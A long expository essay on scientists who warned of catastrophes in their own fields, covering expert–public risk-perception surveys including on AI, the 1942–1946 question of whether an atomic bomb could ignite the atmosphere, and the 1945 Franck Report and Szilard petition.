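# Technical insiders who warned of catastrophe before outsiders did

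## Why insiders are expected to warn last

Scientists and engineers have more than once warned that their own field could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on a national or global scale. In 1945, physicists from the American atomic bomb project urged their government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. In 1974, molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, made by joining DNA from different organisms. Later warnings came from influenza research, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Several of the best-known AI researchers and some AI company employees have said the technology could lead to human extinction.

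Warnings from insiders attract attention partly because they are unexpected. Insiders, meaning people whose expert knowledge of a technology comes from working on it or in its field, tend to judge its risks lower, or its benefits higher, than outsiders do. If this insider optimism were the only influence, campaigners, officials or journalists would raise the alarm about a dangerous technology first, and the people building it would be the last to agree. But insiders also learn of hazards earlier. A physicist with a half-finished calculation can know of a hazard months before anyone outside the laboratory could describe it. Only actual cases can show whether early knowledge speeds up insiders' warnings more than optimism delays them.

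### How well the rule holds

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts felt more concern than excitement about the spread of AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found a gap in the same direction between researchers and the British public. In most earlier controversies, including those over nuclear energy and food biotechnology, scientists also saw lower risks than the public or the journalists covering the story, according to *Scientists worry about some risks more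 than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007).

Experts and the public are about equally concerned about some harms. In the American survey, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. The public worried far more about job losses (56% to 25%). So the experts do see harms, but they expect much more benefit to offset them.

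Rowe and Wright (2001) seriously challenge the idea that experts judge risk differently from the public. Their review of nine empirical studies, *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, found little evidence for it. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic traits that are also associated with risk judgements. Such traits matter for AI, because men are more hopeful about it than women. But sex cannot explain the whole gap between experts and the public that McClain and colleagues found, since 36% of the women among their experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with only 22% of men in the general public. The raw percentages do not rule out that education or income explains more of the gap.

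Insider optimism is a claim about people and the technology they work on, so it doesn't cover every hazard that experts study. Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 US Environmental Protection Agency study in which experts ranked indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, among the worst of 31 environmental problems, while polls of the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower. Even when insiders do work on the technology, the claim can fail on particular points. When Scheufele and colleagues surveyed 363 nanotechnology researchers and 1,015 American adults, the researchers worried less about lost privacy and jobs but more about pollution and new health problems. Scientists and regulators had been arguing over the toxicity of nanomaterials for some time, and the press had barely covered the argument.

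The rule looks weakest for human extinction. In 2022 the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Karger gave the results in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. AI experts gave the highest estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, at 3%, compared with 2% for members of the public in a separate survey and 0.38% for superforecasters. But the public's estimate was unstable. After the researchers showed respondents the odds of some real but unlikely events, the median answer fell to one in 30 million. They had not tried this with the experts. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison with the opposite result, in which American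 voters rated society-wide risks from AI as more likely and more serious than AI experts did. Much seems to depend on which experts answer and how the question is put.

### Why people in a field would worry less

The simplest explanation is that people who fear a technology do not enter the field, or soon leave it. A student who thinks that genetically modified crops will wreck ecosystems is unlikely to spend years learning to make them. A field can become optimistic this way without anyone in it changing their mind.

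*Institutions and GMOs* (Kvakkestad 2010) reports a study in which Kvakkestad and three co-authors asked 62 Scandinavian scientists to rank 36 statements about GM crops, then grouped the scientists with similar rankings. Nearly all fell into two groups, one that stressed how unpredictable the effects on nature were and one that considered the crops useful and no special risk. All 13 ecologists in the two groups took the wary view. Of the 30 molecular biologists, whose discipline supplies the techniques, 22 took the favourable view, as did all 11 scientists employed by GM companies. The researchers note that companies may recruit people who already hold this view, or that working there may lead people to adopt it. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it interviewed the scientists at only one point in time.

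Fear can also draw people into a field. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the report on the 2022 tournament. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people treat preventing human extinction as a priority. Some of those experts may have taken up their subject because it frightened them, which would partly explain their pessimism.

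Careers and funding give insiders a different reason for optimism. Someone who concludes that the work is too dangerous to continue may have to give up a salary, a grant and a reputation. In the GM crop interviews, 16 of the 17 scientists with any money from the GM industry were favourable, against 9 of the 39 with none. Part of that gap reflects discipline, since no ecologist had industry money. Among molecular biologists alone, 15 of 16 with industry money were favourable, against 7 of 14 without it. Even this comparison overstates the effect of a grant, because the funded group includes company staff and the unfunded group includes people doing risk research at an independent foundation. Among molecular biologists at universities, 5 of 6 with industry funding were favourable, against 7 of 10 without it, which is hardly a difference in a sample this small.

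Where experts work may influence their views more than who funds their research. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found differences between toxicologists in industry, universities and government. Among the American AI experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Still, 39% is a large share to distrust their own industry, so a company salary evidently does not determine what someone thinks. It may have more influence on what they say publicly, which an opinion survey is poorly suited to detect.

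The third usual explanation is familiarity. Someone who has run a procedure a thousand times without accident will treat those runs as evidence that it is safe. This reasoning is sound for common accidents but nearly worthless for rare disasters. If each run carried a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, a thousand runs would still pass without incident 99% of the time.

Studies disagree on whether people who are more familiar with AI worry about it more or less. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) cites a finding by Said and colleagues that people who know more about AI tend to underestimate its risks. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites Lee and colleagues, who found that people with more knowledge of ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. Perhaps people come to trust AI by using it rather than by learning about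 it. The kind of knowledge also matters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with the concepts of AI safety research. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who aren't worried don't bother to learn them. In either case, an engineer can know a machine thoroughly and still know very little about how it might cause a disaster.

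### What would count as an exception

These surveys describe averages, but a warning comes from one person or a small group. The 15% of surveyed American AI experts who felt more concern than excitement amount to about 150 people. Any of them could raise an alarm before any official had thought of the problem, without changing the average. An early warning from inside a field is therefore consistent with insiders being optimistic on average, and is an exception only to the narrower expectation that outsiders will warn first.

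How strong an exception an early warning is depends on the person's relation to the work. A builder is an insider whose own work creates the hazard. An adjacent scientist is an expert in a nearby field who understands the work but does not do it. An outsider has no working expertise in the field; most philosophers, campaigners, officials and journalists are outsiders. The builder chose the field, earns a living from it and handles its dangers daily, so all three explanations predict a builder's silence. They give much less reason to expect silence from an adjacent scientist, so an ecologist's warning about GM crops is less surprising than one from the molecular biologist who made them. Builders may not be the most confident group, though, if the sociologist Donald MacKenzie is right that a technology's committed users doubt it least.

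A person can also know of a danger and tell nobody. Knowledge becomes a warning only when the person tells colleagues, officials or the public. The personal risk usually grows with the size of the audience. Raising a worry at a laboratory meeting risks some embarrassment, while taking it to a newspaper can lead to losing one's job and, where the work is secret, to prison. Years may pass between telling one audience and telling the next, so a claim that "the scientists warned" in a given year means little unless it includes whom they warned.

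The word "first" needs the same care, because it depends on whom the insider is compared with. Suppose a company develops a microbe that eats plastic waste, and in 2031 one of its microbiologists tells the research director that the microbe could escape and destroy pipes and cable insulation across the world. The government hears of the danger in 2033 and the newspapers report it in 2034, so the microbiologist was ahead of both the government and the public. But a philosopher had described exactly this disaster in an essay published in 2026, five years before the microbiologist's warning. If the microbiologist had read the essay, the warning was a useful expert confirmation of an outsider's idea, but it was not evidence that insiders see dangers before anyone else.

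Five questions, put to each case, keep these distinctions apart.

1. Who first raised the danger on record? A dated letter or memorandum is better evidence than a memoir written after everyone knew how things turned out.
2. How close did that person stand to the work? A famous scientist may be a builder in one field and an outsider in the next.
3. What did they stand to lose? Some people also stood to gain, through public attention or through a halt to a rival's research.
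4. Whom did they tell, and in what order?
5. What changed afterwards? A halt or a new rule that follows a warning may have had other causes.

Even with careful answers, the sample is biased, because the alarms people remember are the ones that became public and were well documented. An engineer who talks a supervisor out of a dangerous design over lunch leaves no record, and neither does one who raises a worry and hears a convincing answer. The sample also misses insiders who saw a danger and kept quiet, as the rule predicts they would. Leaving out the private warnings makes insiders look slower to speak than they were, while leaving out the people who kept quiet has the opposite effect. Nobody knows how large either group is, so famous cases can show that insiders sometimes warn first but not how often.

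## Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere? 1942–1946

In the second week of July 1942, according to HistoryNet, a small group of physicists began meeting in Le Conte Hall at the University of California, Berkeley. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, had gathered them to work out how an atomic bomb might function. Such a bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Edward Teller, a member of the group, was also interested in fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun. He hoped the heat of a fission bomb would set off fusion in a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and produce a far bigger explosion.

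If a bomb could ignite deuterium, it might ignite other things too. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, said that Teller came to the office one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the bomb made some of the nearby nitrogen fuse, the energy might heat the next layer of air enough to fuse as well, and the reaction could spread around the planet. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

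Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. They discussed it at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Nuclei repel one another because they are positively charged, and two nitrogen nuclei, with seven protons each, repel 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. Bethe thought that Teller accepted the answer very quickly, and that Oppenheimer did too when he returned from Michigan.

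Most of this comes from memory. Bethe was speaking almost fifty years later, and Compton's account dates from 1956. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) draws on a Los Alamos history and gives a slightly different order of events. According to it, Teller's first rough equations suggested that a hydrogen bomb might ignite light elements in the earth's crust, but better calculations had ruled this out by the time of the Berkeley conference. Both versions trace the alarm to Teller, but it is unclear whether it began at Berkeley or was already fading there.

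### The argument of LA-602

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski for a fuller calculation. The best-known result is a secret report, LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. The report is good evidence of how the physicists reasoned, but its date makes it weaker evidence of how much they had established before the test.

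The argument compares two rates. Hot nitrogen produces energy when its nuclei fuse. Hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away without heating the air nearby. The reaction can spread only if, in the same volume of gas,

*energy produced by fusion per second > energy lost as radiation per second.*

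If the gas loses more energy than the reaction produces, it cools and the reaction dies out, however hot the gas was at the start. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller divided the energy lost by the energy produced and called the result the safety factor. Any value above 1 means the reaction cannot sustain itself.

Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that any two nuclei that hit each other hard enough to overcome their repulsion would fuse. They also assumed that every fusion released as much energy as the most energetic likely reaction, in which two nitrogen nuclei become one magnesium nucleus and one helium nucleus. At first, they assumed that all this energy stayed where it was released.

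Even on these assumptions, at every temperature the gas would lose more energy than fusion produced, though the margin narrowed as the gas got hotter. According to *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020), fusion would replace only a thousandth of the energy lost at 11 billion degrees. The safety factor reached its lowest value, about 1.6, at a little over 100 billion degrees. The three physicists called this the one "disquieting" feature of their result.

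A safety factor of 1.6 is small, but it applies to a temperature that no bomb could give the air. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at roughly a million degrees, about 100,000 times lower. The hot region would also have to be very large, because a helium nucleus from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air before giving up its energy, and a smaller fireball would lose energy from its edges. According to LA-602, heating a sphere of that radius would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air, and in practice at most 1% would. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that big, the escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and take more energy from them, which would raise the safety factor further.

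### What the physicists left open

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a remote chance that the air might burn in some less simple way than the one they had analysed. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support, they thought further work "highly desirable".

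Bethe had sounded more confident in public five months earlier. In March 1946 he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that present bombs were safe "by enormous margins" against igniting air, water or earth. He based part of his argument on the sun, where hydrogen at the centre, at about 20 million degrees, takes millions of years to use up the carbon it reacts with. That is at least a hundred trillion times slower than an explosion. His tone differed from that of LA-602 partly because he was discussing existing bombs, while the secret report covered any temperature. He also insisted that any improved bomb would need a new calculation before its first test.

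In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that the nuclei fused less often than LA-602 had assumed. In 1975 the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the calculation by computer, and its director, Batzel, described the results in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975). The Livermore scientists assumed a bomb of 375 megatons, more than seven times the largest ever exploded, and assumed that nitrogen fuses far more readily than it does. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. A simulated sea with over a hundred times the real amount of deuterium did not burn either.

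The physicists of 1942 got the right answer, but Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, doubts that they had checked it well enough to risk the test. Secrecy ruled out external review, and because the scientists wanted a bomb for their country, they may have been too easily persuaded that the test was safe. Ord points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Los Alamos scientists predicted a yield of 5 megatons, but the bomb produced three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. Ord argues that if experts with more knowledge and more time could make a mistake like that, nobody should have been very sure of the earlier calculation.

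The comparison has some force, but the Bravo team left out a source of energy, while the ignition team deliberately overstated theirs. A Bravo-sized error in the fusion rate would have eliminated the calculated margin of 1.6, but only at temperatures that the bomb could not reach. Bravo is a better parallel for the risk that the ignition team had missed an unknown process, and LA-602 itself allows for that possibility. Teller conceded something similar in an October 1945 letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi, writing that the risk had been greater at the first atomic test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make its risks look small.

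Ord's worry about wishful thinking also needs a qualification, because the scientists who hoped the air would not ignite were also hoping to ignite deuterium, and the physics is much the same. Galison and Bernstein describe how, by February 1944, scientists at Los Alamos feared that deuterium would lose heat too fast to ignite, partly through the same collisions between electrons and radiation that protect the air. Teller had a strong incentive to find a way around this cooling and had not found one by the end of the war. If deuterium was that hard to ignite on purpose, nitrogen was very unlikely to ignite by accident. The work on deuterium did not replace outside review, but it did mean that people were looking hard for a flaw in the reassuring answer.

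### Compton's three chances in a million

Many retellings include a probability that does not come from LA-602. Yiu quotes a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, but it came out slightly lower and the work continued. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller, which suggests that people have repeated it loosely.

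The radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's figure in 1975, in an article warning that a nuclear explosion might still set off the air or the oceans. Bethe replied in print, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of the remarks Buck attributed to Compton match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is hard to know how much of the conversation took place. The figure itself appears in Buck's paraphrase, not in a direct quotation.

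Bethe is also an imperfect witness, because he sounded more certain as time passed. Time reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", which is weaker than impossible. But Buck's figure is doubtful even without Bethe's testimony. The known calculations give a ratio between two rates of energy, and a ratio of 1.6 or 1,000 is not a probability. To get odds from it, someone would have had to estimate the chance that the analysis was wrong, and none of the participants' accounts mentions anyone doing that. It is also suspicious that Buck's figure fell just under the limit.

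Compton's fear is better documented than his number. Ord quotes Compton's recollection that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations, which may be why the fear lasted. At Trinity, James Conant, the Harvard president who helped oversee the project, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had ignited. Before the test, Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether it would. Bethe, who had done the calculations, worried that the bomb's initiator would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

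### First because nobody else knew

Teller was fully involved in building the bomb, yet he was the first to raise the danger. He risked almost nothing by speaking up, because he was addressing about eight colleagues who had met to discuss this kind of physics and for whom a frightening calculation was a useful contribution. Oppenheimer then took the matter to a superior who was also a physicist. None of the participants' accounts describes anyone resigning over it, refusing to work or telling anyone outside the project before the test.

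It is also doubtful that people had to be building the bomb to see the danger. The idea occurred to others as soon as they knew such a bomb was possible. In Germany in 1942, the armaments minister Albert Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit. Speer got no final answer and passed the worry on to Hitler, who was "plainly not delighted", according to Speer's memoir. In the United States, the public learned of the bomb in August 1945. By the following March, Bethe was referring to "much public discussion" of a chain reaction in the air, to letters from worried scientists and to a published story in which the whole earth explodes.

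One of those scientists was Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, who wrote to Bethe before the Navy's planned underwater test of 1946. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the argument for running even a slight risk of such a disaster looked very weak. He also feared that the public would turn against science if it later learned that the safety case had been flimsy.

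The insiders' lead over everyone else therefore lasted about as long as the secret. From 1942 to 1945 no American journalist, campaigner or philosopher could have raised the alarm about a bomb they had never heard of. Secrecy kept the question from most insiders too. Before Los Alamos opened, scientists on the project knew only what affected their own work, as the introduction to Serber's *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) explains. Even after the war, the young physicists who measured nitrogen fusion at Oak Ridge were not told directly why anyone wanted the numbers. When a project is this secret, insiders come first by default, so their being first is little evidence of how alert or candid they are.

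Unlike Speer, who could only ask the question, insiders such as Bethe could largely answer it. They saw no need for outside help, so they kept the matter to themselves. Ord suggests two checks that would have worked even inside the secret project: a "red team" ordered to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group of physicists to analyse the problem independently.

Ord also objects that a handful of scientists in one country had no right to decide for everyone whether the checking was good enough, and neither check would have answered that. Asking the rest of the world would have meant revealing the bomb in the middle of a war, but asking their own government would not have. Some of Compton's Chicago scientists did take a warning, the Franck Report, to Washington in June 1945. The Franck Report, however, concerned the use of the bomb on Japan and the arms race that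 might follow.

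## The Franck Report and the Szilard petition, 1945

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who helped write the Franck Report, had by then been warning people about atomic bombs for more than ten years. In September 1933 he was waiting at a London traffic light when he thought of a way to release the energy inside atoms. If a neutron splits an atom of some element and the atom gives off two neutrons, those two can split two more atoms, which give off four neutrons. In a large enough lump of the element, the reaction will keep itself going.

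H. G. Wells, an outsider, had already described where this might lead. His 1914 novel *The World Set Free* imagined a war in which aircraft drop atomic bombs on cities. Szilard read it in 1932. A year later he added a physical mechanism, which gave scientists something to test and officials a reason to listen.

Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning that it might lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. By 1935 he was urging nuclear physicists to share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected Szilard of wanting to profit from his patent and disliked the idea of secret science. The mechanisms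 he was then considering would indeed not have worked. Szilard had expected resistance, writing that precautions would seem premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to help keep further results secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. They disagreed partly about physics, because Fermi doubted that uranium would release enough neutrons, and partly about which mistake would be worse. A false alarm would delay some papers and break with the custom of open publication, but ignoring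 a real danger might help Hitler get a bomb.

By mid-March both men had taken part in experiments suggesting that each split atom released about two neutrons, barely enough for a chain reaction. Fermi agreed to hold back the papers after Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Physicists in Britain and Washington also agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep the pact. His group also feared losing credit and funding, and a mistaken news report had convinced them that Americans had already published the key result. In April the Paris group published its own estimate of three to four neutrons, and physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

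Many of the physicists who resisted Szilard thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about the only design they had considered, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. They had not yet taken seriously the possibility of separating out the rare isotope uranium-235, and nobody had discovered plutonium. The bombs of 1945 used these two materials.

Szilard's campaign for secrecy had more success in 1940. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually persuaded Fermi to withhold it. German scientists later made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and relied instead on deuterium, which they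 never had enough of.

In 1939 Szilard also drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, signed by Albert Einstein, about the urgency of atomic research. Roosevelt's officials set up a committee that did very little at first, but Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, considers Szilard primarily responsible for starting the American bomb project. His most effective warning therefore helped create the weapon he feared. Szilard wanted the United States to have the bomb because he expected Germany to build one.

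### From the German bomb to the arms race

As Germany's defeat approached, some scientists began to worry more about what would follow the war. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was advising the bomb project, urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to consider sharing atomic technology with other countries, including the Soviet Union, as a basis for international control. According to Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, Roosevelt listened sympathetically but Churchill angrily refused. In September the two leaders signed a memorandum rejecting the proposal. Einstein suggested informing leading scientists in other countries directly, but Bohr thought they should respect wartime security.

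Szilard tried to reach Roosevelt in March 1945 with a memorandum. He predicted that an enemy could smuggle atomic bombs into the United States in peacetime, truck them into the major cities and explode them later. Einstein again wrote to the president on his behalf, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. The White House then sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard recalled that Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union "more manageable" in Eastern Europe. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Byrnes refused to pass the memorandum to President Truman.

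Byrnes also sat on the Interim Committee, which the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had formed to advise on atomic policy. On 1 June the committee agreed to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning. Arthur Compton told his senior staff at the Chicago laboratory about the committee, but it is unclear how much he said. The museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) says he reported its conclusions, while Byers thinks he probably left out the recommendation to use the bomb at once. If Byers is right, the Chicago scientists did not know they were arguing against a decision the committee had already made.

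### The argument of the Franck Report

Seven Manhattan Project scientists signed the Franck Report on 11 June 1945. Their chairman, James Franck, had won a Nobel Prize in physics and had overseen development of the process for separating plutonium from irradiated uranium, as *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) recounts. Another member, Glenn Seaborg, had developed the first chemical process for extracting plutonium. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, later credited Franck and Szilard, who was also a member, with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan.

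*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most. British scientists already knew almost as much as the Americans, and Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. The United States could not monopolise uranium either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and so very probably had large deposits.

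The Franck Report argued that having more bombs than a rival would not bring safety either. A country that feared being outnumbered might attack first, perhaps with bombs it had hidden in American cities. Apart from an international agreement, Franck and colleagues could see no protection except scattering American industry and much of the urban population so thinly that no attack could cripple the country. They knew this would be very difficult.

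The Franck Report predicted that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the United States revealed the bomb. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome America's head start and eight to ten to draw level. The report argued that every great power would want to prevent nuclear war, so the obstacle to an agreement was distrust. The first use of the bomb was therefore a diplomatic question, because if America secretly prepared such a weapon and released it without warning, other countries would have little reason to believe its promise to help abolish it.

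Franck and colleagues therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime alliance called itself. They said the United States might still use it against Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum telling Japan to surrender or evacuate the target area.

The Franck Report also made an argument for readers who thought international control was hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, America should delay the start for as long as possible. America would soon be able to make bomb material from common forms of uranium and thorium, and within five or six years it could have a large stockpile. If a race was coming anyway, even a demonstration of the bomb would be too early. Franck and colleagues therefore concluded that a surprise attack on Japan would be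 a mistake whether or not international control was possible.

Franck and his colleagues' case for delay is hard to reconcile with their doubts about secrecy, because it depended on other countries not knowing whether the bomb worked. They conceded that information might leak and start the race anyway. The physicist Klaus Fuchs was already passing details of the bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Their argument from trust did not depend on secrecy, but it required judging how foreign governments would react, and nuclear physicists were no better informed about that than diplomats.

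### The Scientific Panel disagrees

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with one of Stimson's assistants. Compton attached a note complaining that Franck's committee had not mentioned the lives the bomb would probably save. He added that without military use of the bomb, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. Byers considers both complaints mistaken. The committee had argued that lost trust might outweigh the American lives saved, though it had estimated neither. The demonstration it wanted would have warned the world, though less forcefully than destroying a city.

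The physicists Compton, Fermi, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence made up the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel. The panel replied to Stimson on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and inviting suggestions for cooperation. On the main question, the panel wrote that it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

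Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima*, argue that the Panel answered a different question from the one Franck's committee had raised. The committee wanted a demonstration for the allied nations to make postwar control possible, while the Panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. Although Frank von Hippel is Franck's grandson, the texts of the two documents support this criticism. But it is incomplete, because the Panel did consider what would happen after the war. It sided with colleagues who believed that military use would improve international prospects, and did not explain why it would.

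All four members of the Panel had worked at the centre of the project, so they knew at least as much about the bomb as Franck's committee did. The two groups did not disagree about the physics. Franck's committee had written that it did not presume to speak with authority on national and international policy, and the Panel likewise disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems. Lawrence may have had doubts, too. Just after Hiroshima, his friend Karl Darrow recorded that Lawrence had favoured a demonstration, although Lawrence soon played down how long the Panel had discussed it.

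On 21 June the Interim Committee adopted the Panel's view, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Committee member Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, dissented from the decision to give no warning and told Truman in person that an invasion would be unnecessary. By the end of June, Bard, an outsider to the science, had taken his dissent higher in the government than the scientists had taken the Franck Report.

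### How the forecasts turned out

The Franck Report correctly predicted that other nations would have atomic bombs within ten years, ending the American monopoly, and that there would be an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and Britain followed in 1952. Fuchs and other spies had helped the Soviet programme, so the 1949 date does not show how quickly Soviet scientists would have succeeded alone.

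The Franck Report underestimated how powerful nuclear weapons would be. It predicted that in ten years a bomb containing perhaps 20 kilograms of nuclear material might explode with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. The Trinity bomb exploded with about that force five weeks later, using less than a third as much material. By 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb was some 750 times as powerful as Trinity. The Chicago scientists had helped to make the plutonium, but Los Alamos designed the bombs, so people working on the project could be badly informed about the parts they did not work on.

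This mistake is easy to miss in the published text, which is the version most people have read and circulates online as *The "Franck Report"* (1945). In that version, the words "ten years hence" have become "at present", which makes a far too cautious forecast look like an accurate description. The published text also omits a sentence doubting that the first bombs would be enough to break Japan's will or ability to fight. Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, so that sentence would have looked wrong to many readers in 1946. Whether it was wrong is still disputed. Von Hippel and Yoshida think the Soviet attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria mattered more than the bombs.

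Franck and colleagues also thought the American public might not support such an attack. A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% approved of it, although respondents already knew the war was ending.

Nobody can check the committee's central claim, that surprise use would destroy the chance of international control. In October 1947 Szilard wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union had reached a deadlock, and that this did not surprise most of the atomic scientists. But a deadlock was also likely if Stalin never intended to accept control. Von Hippel and Yoshida, who sympathise with the report, suspect that Stalin's paranoia would have led to an arms race even after a demonstration. They also doubt that holding back would have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did.

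### Two versions of a petition

After the Franck Report received no response, Szilard decided to appeal to the president on moral grounds, though he did not expect to succeed. He told colleagues at other sites that scientists should go on record however small the chance of influencing events (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, he wrote, even though those Germans would have risked their lives or liberty by protesting. Scientists on the bomb project risked only the displeasure of the people in charge.

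Szilard (1945) described atomic bombs as primarily a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities" in the first version of his petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, dated 3 July. He compared American air raids on Japan to the German raids on England that Americans had condemned a few years earlier. He asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in that phase of the war, but acknowledged that the question might need to be reconsidered if Japan rejected publicly announced terms. Fifty-nine people at the Chicago laboratory signed this version.

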